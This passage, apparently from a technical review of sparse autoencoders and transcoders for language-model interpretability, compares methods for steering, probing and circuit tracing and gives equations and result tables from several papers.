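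$$\mathbf{f}_t = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}\mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{t+1} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}\mathbf{f}_t + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}$$

Training has two phases. In the first, each network uses 64 latents per token and learns to predict the next activation, except the last one, which learns to match the model's output probabilities. The second phase allows only 32 latents and works backwards from the last layer. The next layer's encoder, now frozen, converts the predicted activation into latents $\hat{\mathbf{f}}_{t+1}$. The loss compares these with the latents $\mathbf{f}_{t+1}$ that the same encoder computes from the real activation:

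$$\mathcal{L}_t = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{f}}_{t+1} - \mathbf{f}_{t+1} \rVert_2^2$$

Only the last network learns directly from the output, and each earlier network learns from a target set by the one after it. Training does not require gradients through the language model. On Gemma-2-2B, training took 12.3 hours, compared with 8.2 for an ordinary SAE and 50 for an end-to-end SAE.

To steer, the researchers average each latent separately over positive and negative examples and take the difference. They multiply the resulting vector by a strength and add it to the latents at every layer. For each method, they choose the strength that changes the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.05 per token, so that no method scores better just because it changes the model's output more.

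The sentiment score is the average shift in a classifier's probability that the generated text is positive, with steering in both directions. The truthfulness score is the improvement in accuracy on 163 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. These are the results on GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Sentiment | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder for all layers | 0.133 | 0.267 |
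| SAE | 0.146 | 0.293 |
| Transcoder | 0.155 | 0.332 |
| TopK SAE | 0.162 | 0.352 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.170 | 0.391 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.174 | 0.432 |
| Crosscoder (latents shared across layers) | 0.178 | 0.412 |
| Sparse-to-Sparse | 0.197 | 0.498 |

Across eight models and the two tasks, Sparse-to-Sparse came first in 15 of 16 comparisons and significantly beat every baseline in 12. It missed first place only for sentiment on Pythia-160M, where the end-to-end SAE did slightly better. The paper doesn't state the unit of the truthfulness scores, so the size of the gain is harder to interpret than the ranking. If the scores are fractions, the gain from steering equals nearly half of all the questions, but if they are percentage points, it equals less than one question on average.

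End-to-end SAEs also steered better than ordinary SAEs on all eight models, although Karvonen found that they did worse on RAVEL and absorption. Kaneko and colleagues steer with a weighted combination of many latents, which can work even if no single latent isolates sentiment. The RAVEL and absorption tests depend more on how well the dictionary separates one concept from another.

It is not entirely clear why Sparse-to-Sparse does better. It made two passes over the training text, while the baselines made one. The researchers gave another network the same extra training but kept the next activation as its target. That network preserved the model's output less well, but they report no steering scores for it. The change in sparsity between phases also matters. When both phases used 64 latents, the sentiment score on GPT-2 Large was 0.171, slightly below the end-to-end SAE's 0.174.

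This way of steering worsens the model's predictions even at zero strength, because the networks replace the model's activations at every layer and nothing restores what they miss. On GPT-2 Large, this replacement raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 6.8%. The steering scores don't include this loss because they measure changes from each method's own unsteered output. The same labelled examples would also give a difference of class means in the raw activations, which can steer the model without this loss. Kaneko and colleagues did not test that method.

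## Finetuning the dictionary on data from the task

The methods covered so far change an SAE's encoder, its loss or its target. Researchers can also keep the design and train the SAE on text closer to the task. The SAE then learns latents for concepts that a general-purpose SAE misses. This training has improved probing and targeted interventions, but in the most thorough probing test, by Google DeepMind, it closed only about half the gap between SAE probes and a dense linear probe.

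### Why rare concepts get no latent

An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training minimises its average error over all the tokens in its training text. A latent for a rare concept barely changes that average. Suppose a latent removes 10 units of squared error wherever its concept occurs, which is on one token in a million. It lowers the average error by 0.00001. A latent that removes 0.1 units on one token in a thousand lowers it by 0.0001, so training favours the second latent. If the rare concept occurs on one token in 10,000 in a different training set, its latent lowers the average by 0.001, and training favours it instead.

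*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested how training data affects SAEs for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. They trained two ReLU SAEs on the same layer, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. One used the Pile, a general text collection, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with language models. On chats, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance with an L0 of 57, while the Pile SAE explained 75% with an L0 of 75. On Pile text, the Pile SAE was ahead by a similar margin.

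The researchers then calculated the model's "refusal direction", the difference between its mean activations at the end of harmful and harmless requests. They passed the same activations through each SAE and recalculated the direction from the reconstructions. The chat SAE preserved it better. It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate the direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did.

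The chat SAE's closest latent fired mostly at the end of harmful requests, while the Pile SAE's closest latent fired on words that refer to harm. Kissane and colleagues think this is because general text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains harmful requests. The training text also mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on chat data using the base version of Qwen preserved the refusal direction better than one trained on the Pile using the chat version.

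In a steering test on refusals, removing the chat latent's direction had a larger effect than removing the Pile latent's direction, and a slightly larger effect than removing the refusal direction. This is a rare case of an SAE latent matching a supervised steering direction. But the researchers found the latent by comparing every latent with that supervised direction, so they needed just as many labels with the SAE as without it. They checked for side effects only by reading some of the model's outputs.

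They trained only one SAE on each dataset, which makes it harder to rule out chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them when only the random seed differed.

### Specialised SAEs for rare concepts

Researchers may have only a few examples of the text they care about. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) use such examples to search a large corpus for similar documents, then finetune a general-purpose SAE on those documents. For physics, they started with 9,200 tokens and retrieved 13.9 million. At L0 values between 60 and 140, the specialised SAE harmed Gemma-2B's predictions on physics text less than an SAE finetuned on the whole corpus did. Its latents also covered more of the rare physics terms.

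They also tried a loss that gives more weight to the examples an SAE reconstructs worst:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}_t = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t \mathcal{L}_i}\right)$$

When $t$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, it is 2.43 at $t = 1$ and 2.93 at $t = 10$. With a large $t$, the latents covered more rare concepts and their descriptions predicted their activations better, but Muhamed and colleagues found that each latent allowed less precise control. They used the ordinary loss for their intervention test.

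That test used Pythia-70M on the task with male professors and female nurses. The researchers used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens and finetuned SAEs throughout the model. They then removed the gender latents and, in some runs, retrained the classifier on the original biased data. The worst-group column gives the lowest accuracy among the combinations of gender and profession.

| Method | Accuracy on professions | Worst-group accuracy |
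|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| General SAE | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Specialised SAE | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| General SAE, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Specialised SAE, classifier retrained | 93.4% | 89.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% |

Finetuning the SAE raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but by only 0.5 points when the classifier was retrained. Finetuning helped more when the general SAE had fewer latents. When the general SAE had 4,096 of its 32,768 latents, worst-group accuracy after retraining was 57.1%, compared with 88.5% for the finetuned SAE.

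Muhamed and colleagues used the balanced data to rank latents by their effect on gender accuracy, so the classifier trained on balanced data is a fairer baseline here than in most tests of this kind. Someone with those labels could train that classifier directly, and it had the best worst-group accuracy.

### Detecting harmful intent in chat prompts

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a probing experiment in which they finetuned SAEs on chats. The task was to detect whether a user's prompt to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had harmful intent. The label depended on intent, not on whether the model would refuse the request.

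The researchers used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The out-of-distribution examples came from different datasets and included harmless prompts that looked harmful and harmful prompts with disguised intent. The types of disguise and harmless rewording also differed from those in the training data. The researchers probed layer 20, where results were most reliable, and generally used each latent's highest value in the prompt.

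They expected a dense probe to do better on familiar prompts but thought a sparse SAE probe might do better on unfamiliar ones. A dense probe can use many subtle patterns that happen to predict the label in the training data. A probe limited to a few latents might rely on the main concepts instead, if the SAE has latents for them.

The team's first results with Gemma Scope SAEs were disappointing, and they suspected the training data. Google DeepMind had trained those SAEs on the chat model's activations, but the text was ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts. It contained none of the model's replies to users. The team therefore trained new SAEs from scratch on chats and finetuned existing ones, with several variations:

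- They started from SAEs for either the base model or the chat model.
- They began finetuning from an earlier checkpoint, so that the total number of training steps matched that of an SAE trained from scratch.
- They reset some of the latents to random values before finetuning, in case the existing latents could not easily adapt to new concepts.
- They added the prompts from the probing task to the finetuning text, in some runs repeating them several times.

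Training on chats improved probing, but the variants showed little systematic difference. The team thought the experiment might be too noisy to detect a difference. They used finetuned SAEs for the main results because finetuning was the quickest method.

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. Probes with one latent were much worse and could not fit even the training data. Finetuning the SAEs improved these probes substantially, and the best single latent came close to the dense probe in some cases. Overall, finetuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

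Adding more latents also helped. A probe with at least five latents came close to the dense probe, and one with about 20 could fit the training set. These probes were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but got worse on unfamiliar ones, while the dense probe did not. The team had expected the opposite. The result agrees with the 113-dataset study by Kantamneni and colleagues and contributed to the team's decision to deprioritize SAE research.

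The comparison is mostly fair, since both kinds of probe used the same labelled examples. However, the dense probe's score left almost no room for an SAE to do better. Smith and colleagues had also used SAEs to clean the data before the test. For example, a latent for question marks separated the two classes well because only the harmless training prompts included questions. Without the cleaning, the dense probe might have learned this shortcut and done worse on new prompts. The team acknowledged that the cleaning put SAEs at a slight disadvantage, but thought it could have found the problem without SAEs.

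### What the reconstruction loses

A probe on a few latents can fail because the information is spread over many latents or because the SAE has lost it. To separate these explanations, Smith and colleagues trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. Such a probe can combine all the entries of the reconstruction, so it doesn't depend on finding a few good latents. A linear probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ splits the original activation into two parts:

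$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{e}$$

A probe on the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ loses the second term, which comes from the reconstruction error $\mathbf{e}$. The table shows how much lower these probes scored than probes on the original activations.

| SAE | Training | Test | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
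| Finetuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUC, as the other results suggest, the out-of-distribution scores were about 0.951 before finetuning and 0.960 after. The reconstructions contained almost all the information needed to classify familiar prompts. But some of what helps on unfamiliar prompts was in the reconstruction error, and most of it stayed there after finetuning.

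Finetuning reduced this loss by only about a fifth but closed about half the gap for sparse probes. It may therefore have worked mainly by concentrating information that the SAE already preserved into fewer latents. This conclusion is tentative because the two gaps come from different probes and the change of 0.009 could be noise.

Adding the task's own prompts made no significant difference, so a shortage of relevant training text probably doesn't explain the remaining gap by itself. Smith and colleagues suggested that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAEs might represent those concepts poorly. The SAEs might also have latents that represent misleading patterns as clearly as others represent the real concept, in which case nothing would lead a sparse probe to select the latents for the real concept instead.

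*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* also reports mixed results on unfamiliar data, using Gemma 2 SAEs to detect whether a question is answerable. Dense probes did better than SAE latents within each domain, and the latents performed inconsistently on new domains.

### Medical and other domain-specific SAEs

Other work on domain-specific SAEs has mostly measured reconstruction. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. On medical text, these SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs. In their discussion section, O'Neill and colleagues claim that the medical SAEs also allow more precise steering, but they describe no steering experiment.

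Finetuning an SAE on one domain can make it worse on other text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) finetuned all the weights of a general SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on United Nations debates. The variance the SAE explained rose from 69% to 85% on the debates. On general text, it fell from 72% to 52%, even though the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 81.

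As an alternative, they froze the original SAE and trained a second one, with 1,024 latents, to predict its reconstruction error. They then added the two outputs together:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \hat{\mathbf{e}}$$

This explained 77% of the variance on the debates and left the result on general text unchanged. Variance explained on Russian text rose from 46% to 73%. The method can add a latent for a missing concept, but it doesn't change the existing latents, so it cannot repair one that misses some cases because of absorption. Koriagin and colleagues measured reconstruction, sparsity and the model's predictions, but not probing or steering.

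### Training latents with labels

For all these SAEs, researchers used concept labels only after training, to choose latents or fit a probe. Adding labels to an SAE's loss makes the method partly supervised, so if it does better than an ordinary SAE, the labels may be the reason.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, first train an ordinary SAE and then continue training it with labels. They reserve one latent for each concept they want to control. With $\mathbf{z}_c$ for these reserved latents and $\mathbf{z}_r$ for the rest, the loss is

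$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_1 \mathrm{CE}(\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{z}_c), y) + \lambda_2 \lVert \mathrm{corr}(\mathbf{z}_c, \mathbf{z}_r) \rVert_F^2 + \lambda_3 \mathrm{CE}(\mathrm{softmax}(V(\mathbf{z}_c)), a)$$

The first term is the usual reconstruction and sparsity loss. The second trains the correct reserved latent, given the concept label $y$, to be the most active. The third penalises correlations between the reserved latents and the others, so that the same information does not appear in both. In the last term, a small extra network $V$ predicts the answer $a$ to the question from the reserved latents alone.

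The researchers tested this on GPT-2, which they had finetuned to answer questions about 1,000 invented people. The six concepts were types of fact, such as a person's birth date or university. Swapping the birth date concept for the university one, for example, should make the model answer a question about someone's birth date with their university. Swaps worked 94.8% of the time. In a harder task that required two linked facts, they succeeded four times as often as with an ordinary SAE.

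An ordinary SAE is a weak baseline for this method. The second term of the AlignSAE loss is almost the same as the loss for multiclass logistic regression, apart from the ReLU in the encoder. The reserved latents are therefore close to supervised linear probes, and a fair test would compare them with logistic regression trained on the same labels and, for steering, with differences of class means. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the match between latents and concepts comes from their training objective and may not reflect how the model itself organises the information.

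Härle and colleagues published a similar method, G-SAE, in 2025. Its main evaluation measures how exclusively each latent represents one concept, which tests control less directly than checking whether interventions change the model's answers.

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses pairs of texts in place of concept labels. The two texts in a pair differ in several unknown concepts, and the SAE is trained to explain the difference between their activations with as few concept changes as possible. The paper reports that this SAE steers better than ordinary SAEs and some supervised methods in many settings. But it measures steering by how closely the edited activation matches a target text's activation, which doesn't show that the model would write better text after the edit.

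## Transcoders and skip transcoders against sparse autoencoders

A transcoder takes the input of one of the model's components, usually an MLP, and learns to predict that component's output, whereas an SAE learns to reconstruct its own input. Transcoder latents are easier to describe than those of SAEs trained on the same MLPs. A skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from input to output, also harms the model's predictions less than an SAE does. There is much less evidence that transcoders do better on tasks. Their probing results are mixed, and only a few experiments test steering or other interventions.

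### The same network with a different input

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the activation that enters an MLP and $\mathbf{y}$ the MLP's output. A TopK SAE trained on the output minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{y} - W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{y} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2$$

A TopK transcoder minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{y} - W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}) - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2$$

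The only difference between the two is that the SAE's encoder receives $\mathbf{y}$ and the transcoder's receives $\mathbf{x}$. The transcoder's problem is harder because it has to approximate the MLP's computation, while the SAE only has to reproduce its own input.

Suppose an MLP adds the same "France" direction to the activation whenever the text mentions Paris or Lyon. An SAE trained on the MLP's output can have a latent for "France", but that latent does not show what caused the MLP to add the direction. A transcoder latent pairs an input direction with an output direction, so it describes a step in the computation, such as "Paris or Lyon leads to France".

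Steering with a transcoder works much as it does with an SAE. Fixing a latent at a chosen value adds that latent's direction to the MLP's output, so better reconstruction alone does not improve the edit.

### What the linear path takes over

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path around the latents:

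$$f(\mathbf{x}) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_2$$

$W_1$ is the encoder and $W_2$ the decoder. At the start of training, $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ are zero and $\mathbf{b}_2$ is the MLP's average output, so the network gives the same output for every token.

Without the linear path, a transcoder's output can change only along 32 directions as long as the same 32 latents stay active, while a real MLP's output can change along many more. Suppose that an MLP, among other computations, also halves every entry of its input. No set of 32 latents can reproduce this for inputs with thousands of entries, but a skip transcoder reproduces it exactly if $W_{\text{skip}}$ is half the identity matrix. Paulo and colleagues believe that the linear path lets the latents learn important features instead of approximating the linear part of the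 MLP.

The skip transcoder's linear path is not sparse and has no latents, so what passes through it is left unexplained. If the path carries part of a concept, zeroing the concept's latent leaves that part in place. The researchers left a closer analysis of the path to future work.

### Tracing the effect of one latent on another

Much of the interest in transcoders comes from circuit tracing, which follows a model's computation from latent to latent. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) showed that transcoders make this possible in fine detail. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) explains why it is difficult with SAEs. An SAE latent affects a later one through the MLPs between them. This effect usually involves many nonlinear neurons, so it depends on what else is present on the token.

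If transcoders replace the MLPs, the effect splits into direct steps. Suppose latent $i$ writes the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and a latent $j$ in a later layer reads the direction $\mathbf{e}_j$. Leaving aside attention and normalisation, latent $i$ adds the following amount to latent $j$'s pre-activation on the same token:

$$A_{i \to j} = f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)$$

Latent $i$ adds 2 if its strength is 4 and the dot product is 0.5. The dot product is the same for all texts, and only the strength varies.

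To apply this to a whole model, researchers fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for one text and add each transcoder's error back. The resulting model reproduces the original output exactly, and every pre-activation is an exact sum of contributions. But this accuracy depends partly on the error terms, which contain everything the transcoders missed. When Mazur and colleagues traced latents on image tokens in an image generator, earlier latents supplied 46% of the pre-activation to be explained and error terms supplied 30%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes that the graph doesn't explain why the model attends where it does, because the attention patterns are fixed.

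In an ordinary transcoder, each latent writes only to its own layer, so a concept that persists through the model may need a new latent at every layer. Anthropic introduced cross-layer transcoders in 2025, which let a latent write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training them, describes separate decoders for each pair of layers. Apart from a constant, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell'$ is

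$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}\,\mathbf{f}_{\ell}$$

These networks are still far from replacing the model's own MLPs. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a model that runs entirely on cross-layer reconstructions makes the same top prediction as the original on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile. Writing across layers also doesn't always improve fidelity. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports very similar performance for cross-layer and ordinary transcoders in an image model. Both performed worse when they replaced many layers at once.

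### Higher interpretability scores and lower loss

Paulo and colleagues trained TopK SAEs and skip transcoders on the MLPs of four language models, using 8 billion tokens for each. To score a latent, they had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of it from 40 examples. In the detection test, Llama then used the description to predict which of 100 further texts activated the latent. In the fuzzing test, it judged whether the latent activated on highlighted tokens. Random guessing would score 50% on both.

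The table shows fuzzing scores and the percentage by which each network raised the model's cross-entropy, with 32 active latents per token.

| Model | Latents | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
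| Gemma-2-2B | 131,072 | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Detection scores rose too, from 75.8% to 79.6% on Gemma-2-2B. Descriptions of transcoder latents also stayed accurate at lower activation strengths, where descriptions of SAE latents failed more often.

The two improvements have different causes. The team also trained plain transcoders on Pythia-160M, which had a fuzzing score of 85.4%. This was almost as high as the skip transcoder's, so most of the gain in interpretability came from predicting the output from the input. But the plain transcoders raised the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did. Adding the linear path brought the loss below the SAE's.

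The size of the gain on Gemma-2-2B is uncertain because the SAEs seem to have been unusually poor. They explained only 17–22% of the variance in the MLP's output at the four layers tested, compared with at least 76% on Pythia-160M. Skip transcoders explained 67–82% on Gemma. An SAE receives the activation it must reproduce as input, so a training problem may explain such low figures. Paulo and colleagues trained all their networks without the extra loss that Gao and colleagues had used to prevent dead latents, but they don't say whether dead latents caused theSAEs' poor results.

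Some of the gain in interpretability may also come from how often latents fire. The transcoders had more rare latents and fewer frequent ones than the SAEs, and rare latents may be easier to describe. The fuzzing and detection scores weight all latents equally, and a different weighting can change a ranking. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), skip transcoders whose latents can only be on or off scored higher than ordinary skip transcoders when latents were weighted equally, but slightly lower when each latent was weighted by how often it fired.

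### Probing and absorption

Paulo and colleagues also ran SAEBench's sparse probing and absorption tests. The table averages their results over six layers of Pythia-160M, seven of Llama 3.2 1B and three of Gemma-2-2B.

| Model | Variance explained, SAE | Variance explained, skip transcoder | Probing accuracy, SAE | Probing accuracy, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 85.5% | 89.7% | 67.1% | 70.0% |
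| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.3% | 82.5% | 71.0% | 72.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.1% | 73.7% | 76.8% | 73.9% |

The researchers describe probing performance as similar, with a small advantage for skip transcoders in later layers. This is fair for the two smaller models, but on Gemma the SAE was ahead by 0.9, 4.0 and 3.7 percentage points at layers 10, 14 and 18. The two larger gaps slightly exceed the 3.5 points that Chanin's audit suggests are needed to tell two SAEs apart with one-latent probes.

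Gemma is also the model on which skip transcoders had by far the largest advantage in reconstruction. One possible reason this did not help probing is that a probe uses only the latents, while the variance explained includes the linear path's contribution. A transcoder's latents also depend on the MLP's input, whereas an SAE's depend on the MLP's output, so the two probes have different information available.

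Paulo and colleagues found it surprising that transcoders were competitive, since they aren't trained to preserve the information in their input. The paper includes no dense probe on the same activations, so it doesn't show whether transcoders narrow the gap to supervised probes.

Absorption rates varied too much across layers to clearly rank skip transcoders against SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, skip transcoders had lower rates at three of four layers but a higher rate at layer 18 (53.3% versus 26.3%). On Llama 3.2 1B, their rate was far lower at layer 0 (4.7% versus 80.7%) and far higher at layer 14 (52.0% versus 0.1%). The researchers had not expected an improvement. Transcoders, like SAEs, are trained to use few active latents, so a more specific latent can still take over the content of a general one. They suggest that Matryoshka training could reduce absorption in both.

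Quirke and colleagues tested whether finetuning skip transcoders on the language model's output would improve probing. On SmolLM2-135M, the average accuracy over four layers was 67.3% before finetuning and 67.6% afterwards. As with TopK SAEs, training on the model's output seems to improve probing very little.

### Why unlearning and concept removal are missing

Paulo and colleagues did not run SAEBench's unlearning and concept-removal tests because, they explain, these tests require the latents to contain all the information at a given position in the residual stream. A transcoder represents only what one MLP adds to that stream. If earlier layers have already written hazardous knowledge or a person's gender into the stream, that information bypasses the MLP, and removing a transcoder latent does not affect it.

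The same applies to an SAE trained on the MLP's output, so these tests would not have suited either method. They would suit an SAE trained on the residual stream, where much of the work on probing and steering uses SAEs. Paulo and colleagues recommend transcoders over those SAEs too, at least for people who plan to train several. They argue that SAEs on neighbouring layers of the residual stream learn very similar latents, which wastes compute, while SAEs on neighbouring MLPs learn different ones. Their argument is about efficiency, and their experiments don't include residual-stream SAEs.

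They also point out that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ makes a skip transcoder predict the whole residual stream after the MLP. The missing tests would still not be possible, because the information from earlier layers would pass through the linear path instead of the latents.

### Gemma Scope's opposite result

In its 2024 paper on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind had reported a less favourable result. It trained JumpReLU transcoders on the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B and found that they raised the model's loss more than MLP-output SAEs with the same L0. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the reverse on GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind offered four possible explanations:

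- Transcoders may not scale as well as SAEs to larger or more modern models. Gemma 2, unlike GPT-2 small, has gated MLPs, which multiply two transformed copies of the input together.
- JumpReLU may improve SAEs more than it improves transcoders.
- There may be an error in Google DeepMind's transcoders or in Dunefsky and colleagues' SAEs.
- Other differences in training, such as the learning rate and the treatment of dead latents, may have favoured SAEs in Google DeepMind's experiment.

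The later results from Pythia-160M make it less likely that the first two explanations are sufficient. Pythia is a small model without gated MLPs, and Paulo and colleagues used TopK instead of JumpReLU. Their plain transcoders still raised the loss more than SAEs at five of six layers, and by the same amount at layer 0. The simplest explanation is that plain transcoders often raise the loss more because their task is harder, and that the linear path more than makes up for this. However, Google DeepMind's 2024 transcoders had no linear path, and Paulo and colleagues report no plain transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, so the two papers don't test this on the same model.

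Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs with matching designs on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. At the same L0, transcoders without a linear path reconstructed MLP outputs about as well as SAEs or modestly better in all six settings.

### A language model with known features

None of these comparisons shows whether a latent matches something the model really uses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model for which this can be checked. It has five layers and learned from short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active are kept on each token:

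$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf{x}))$$

The MLP's output is therefore always a weighted sum of eight known directions. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret, scoring 0.866 in an automated test, compared with 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss.

The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents. They compared the true output directions $\mathbf{u}_i$ with the learned directions $\mathbf{r}_j$ by finding the closest match for each true direction and averaging the cosine similarities:

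$$\text{similarity} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\left(\max_{j}\,\frac{\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{r}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{u}_i \rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{r}_j \rVert}\right)$$

The table gives the results for five settings, averaged over three random seeds. Error is the normalised squared error of the reconstruction.

| Setting | Error, SAE | Error, transcoder | Similarity, SAE | Similarity, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
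| TopK, k = 4 | 0.068 | 0.024 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, k = 8 | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.053 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

The transcoder outperformed the SAE on every metric in every setting. One of these metrics, the comparison of encoder directions, is not like for like, because it matches the transcoder's encoder with the directions that the neurons read, but the SAE's encoder with the directions that they write.

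Even the transcoder's directions were far from exact, since a cosine similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Steering with such a direction would push the activation about as far perpendicular to the true direction as along it. The directions were this inaccurate even though the transcoder had the right width and sparsity and a reconstruction error below 1%.

The design of this model may favour transcoders. With k = 8, a transcoder can copy $V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$ and reproduce the MLP perfectly, because the MLP has the same form. The SAE can also store the correct output directions, but its encoder must identify the eight active neurons from their combined output. The 8,192 directions overlap heavily in a 256-dimensional space, so a linear encoder may pick the wrong ones.

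Korznikov and colleagues argue that the result doesn't depend on this match, because the model's output fits the assumptions behind SAEs exactly and the transcoder still did better when its k or its activation rule differed from the MLP's. This only partly addresses the concern. In all five settings, the transcoder still computed 8,192 linear functions of the input and kept the largest values, which is how this MLP selects its neurons. An ordinary MLP isn't limited to a few active neurons, and a sparse network may describe its computation poorly. The experiment is good evidence that transcoders recover sparse computations better than SAEs do, but it doesn't show that ordinary language models work this way. It also didn't test probing or steering with the learned latents.

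### Interpretability scores and effects on the model

Latents that are easier to describe are not necessarily more important to the model's performance. Quirke and colleagues tested this by sorting latents into groups by fuzzing score, with about the same total number of activations in each group, and measuring how much the language model's loss rose when they removed each group. Almost all the groups had nearly the same effect, and only two groups with very high scores differed clearly, so for most latents the score was unrelated to importance. The higher scores of transcoder latents are an advantage for reading a model's computation, but they are weak evidence about how well those latents work for steering or removal.

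Kaneko and colleagues made the most direct steering comparison, using GPT-2 Large. The plain transcoder ranked between the ordinary SAE and the TopK SAE, and the cross-layer transcoder ranked above all three. The scores are in the section on end-to-end training.

*STR* (2026) also steers through a transcoder's latents, aiming to reduce side effects. It trains the transcoder with supervision, then fits a steering direction in its latent space. Even if this works well, it would not show that an unsupervised transcoder steers better than an SAE, because the gain could come from the labels.

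Removing latents can fail to remove a concept if too much information remains in the transcoder's error term. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) searches for groups of transcoder latents that cause a model to express a concept. For some prompts, the researchers could remove essentially all the most active latents without changing the output. They found groups that had an effect for only seven words, including "dog", "run" and "red". Their attempt to switch the model from one relation to another, by removing one group and strengthening a different one, reached an accuracy of 27% at the best strength. They attributed the poor results at least partly to information in the error term.

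Circuit tracing might still help people choose which latents to edit, and Mazur and colleagues tested this on their image generator. When prompted for an object in an unusual colour, such as a white stop sign, the model often drew it in red. The researchers suppressed the latent for red and three others, using several methods to choose those three. The table shows the results for 240 images per method, judged by a person who did not know which method produced each image.

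| Latents suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red latent only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red latent and the three that most often fired with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
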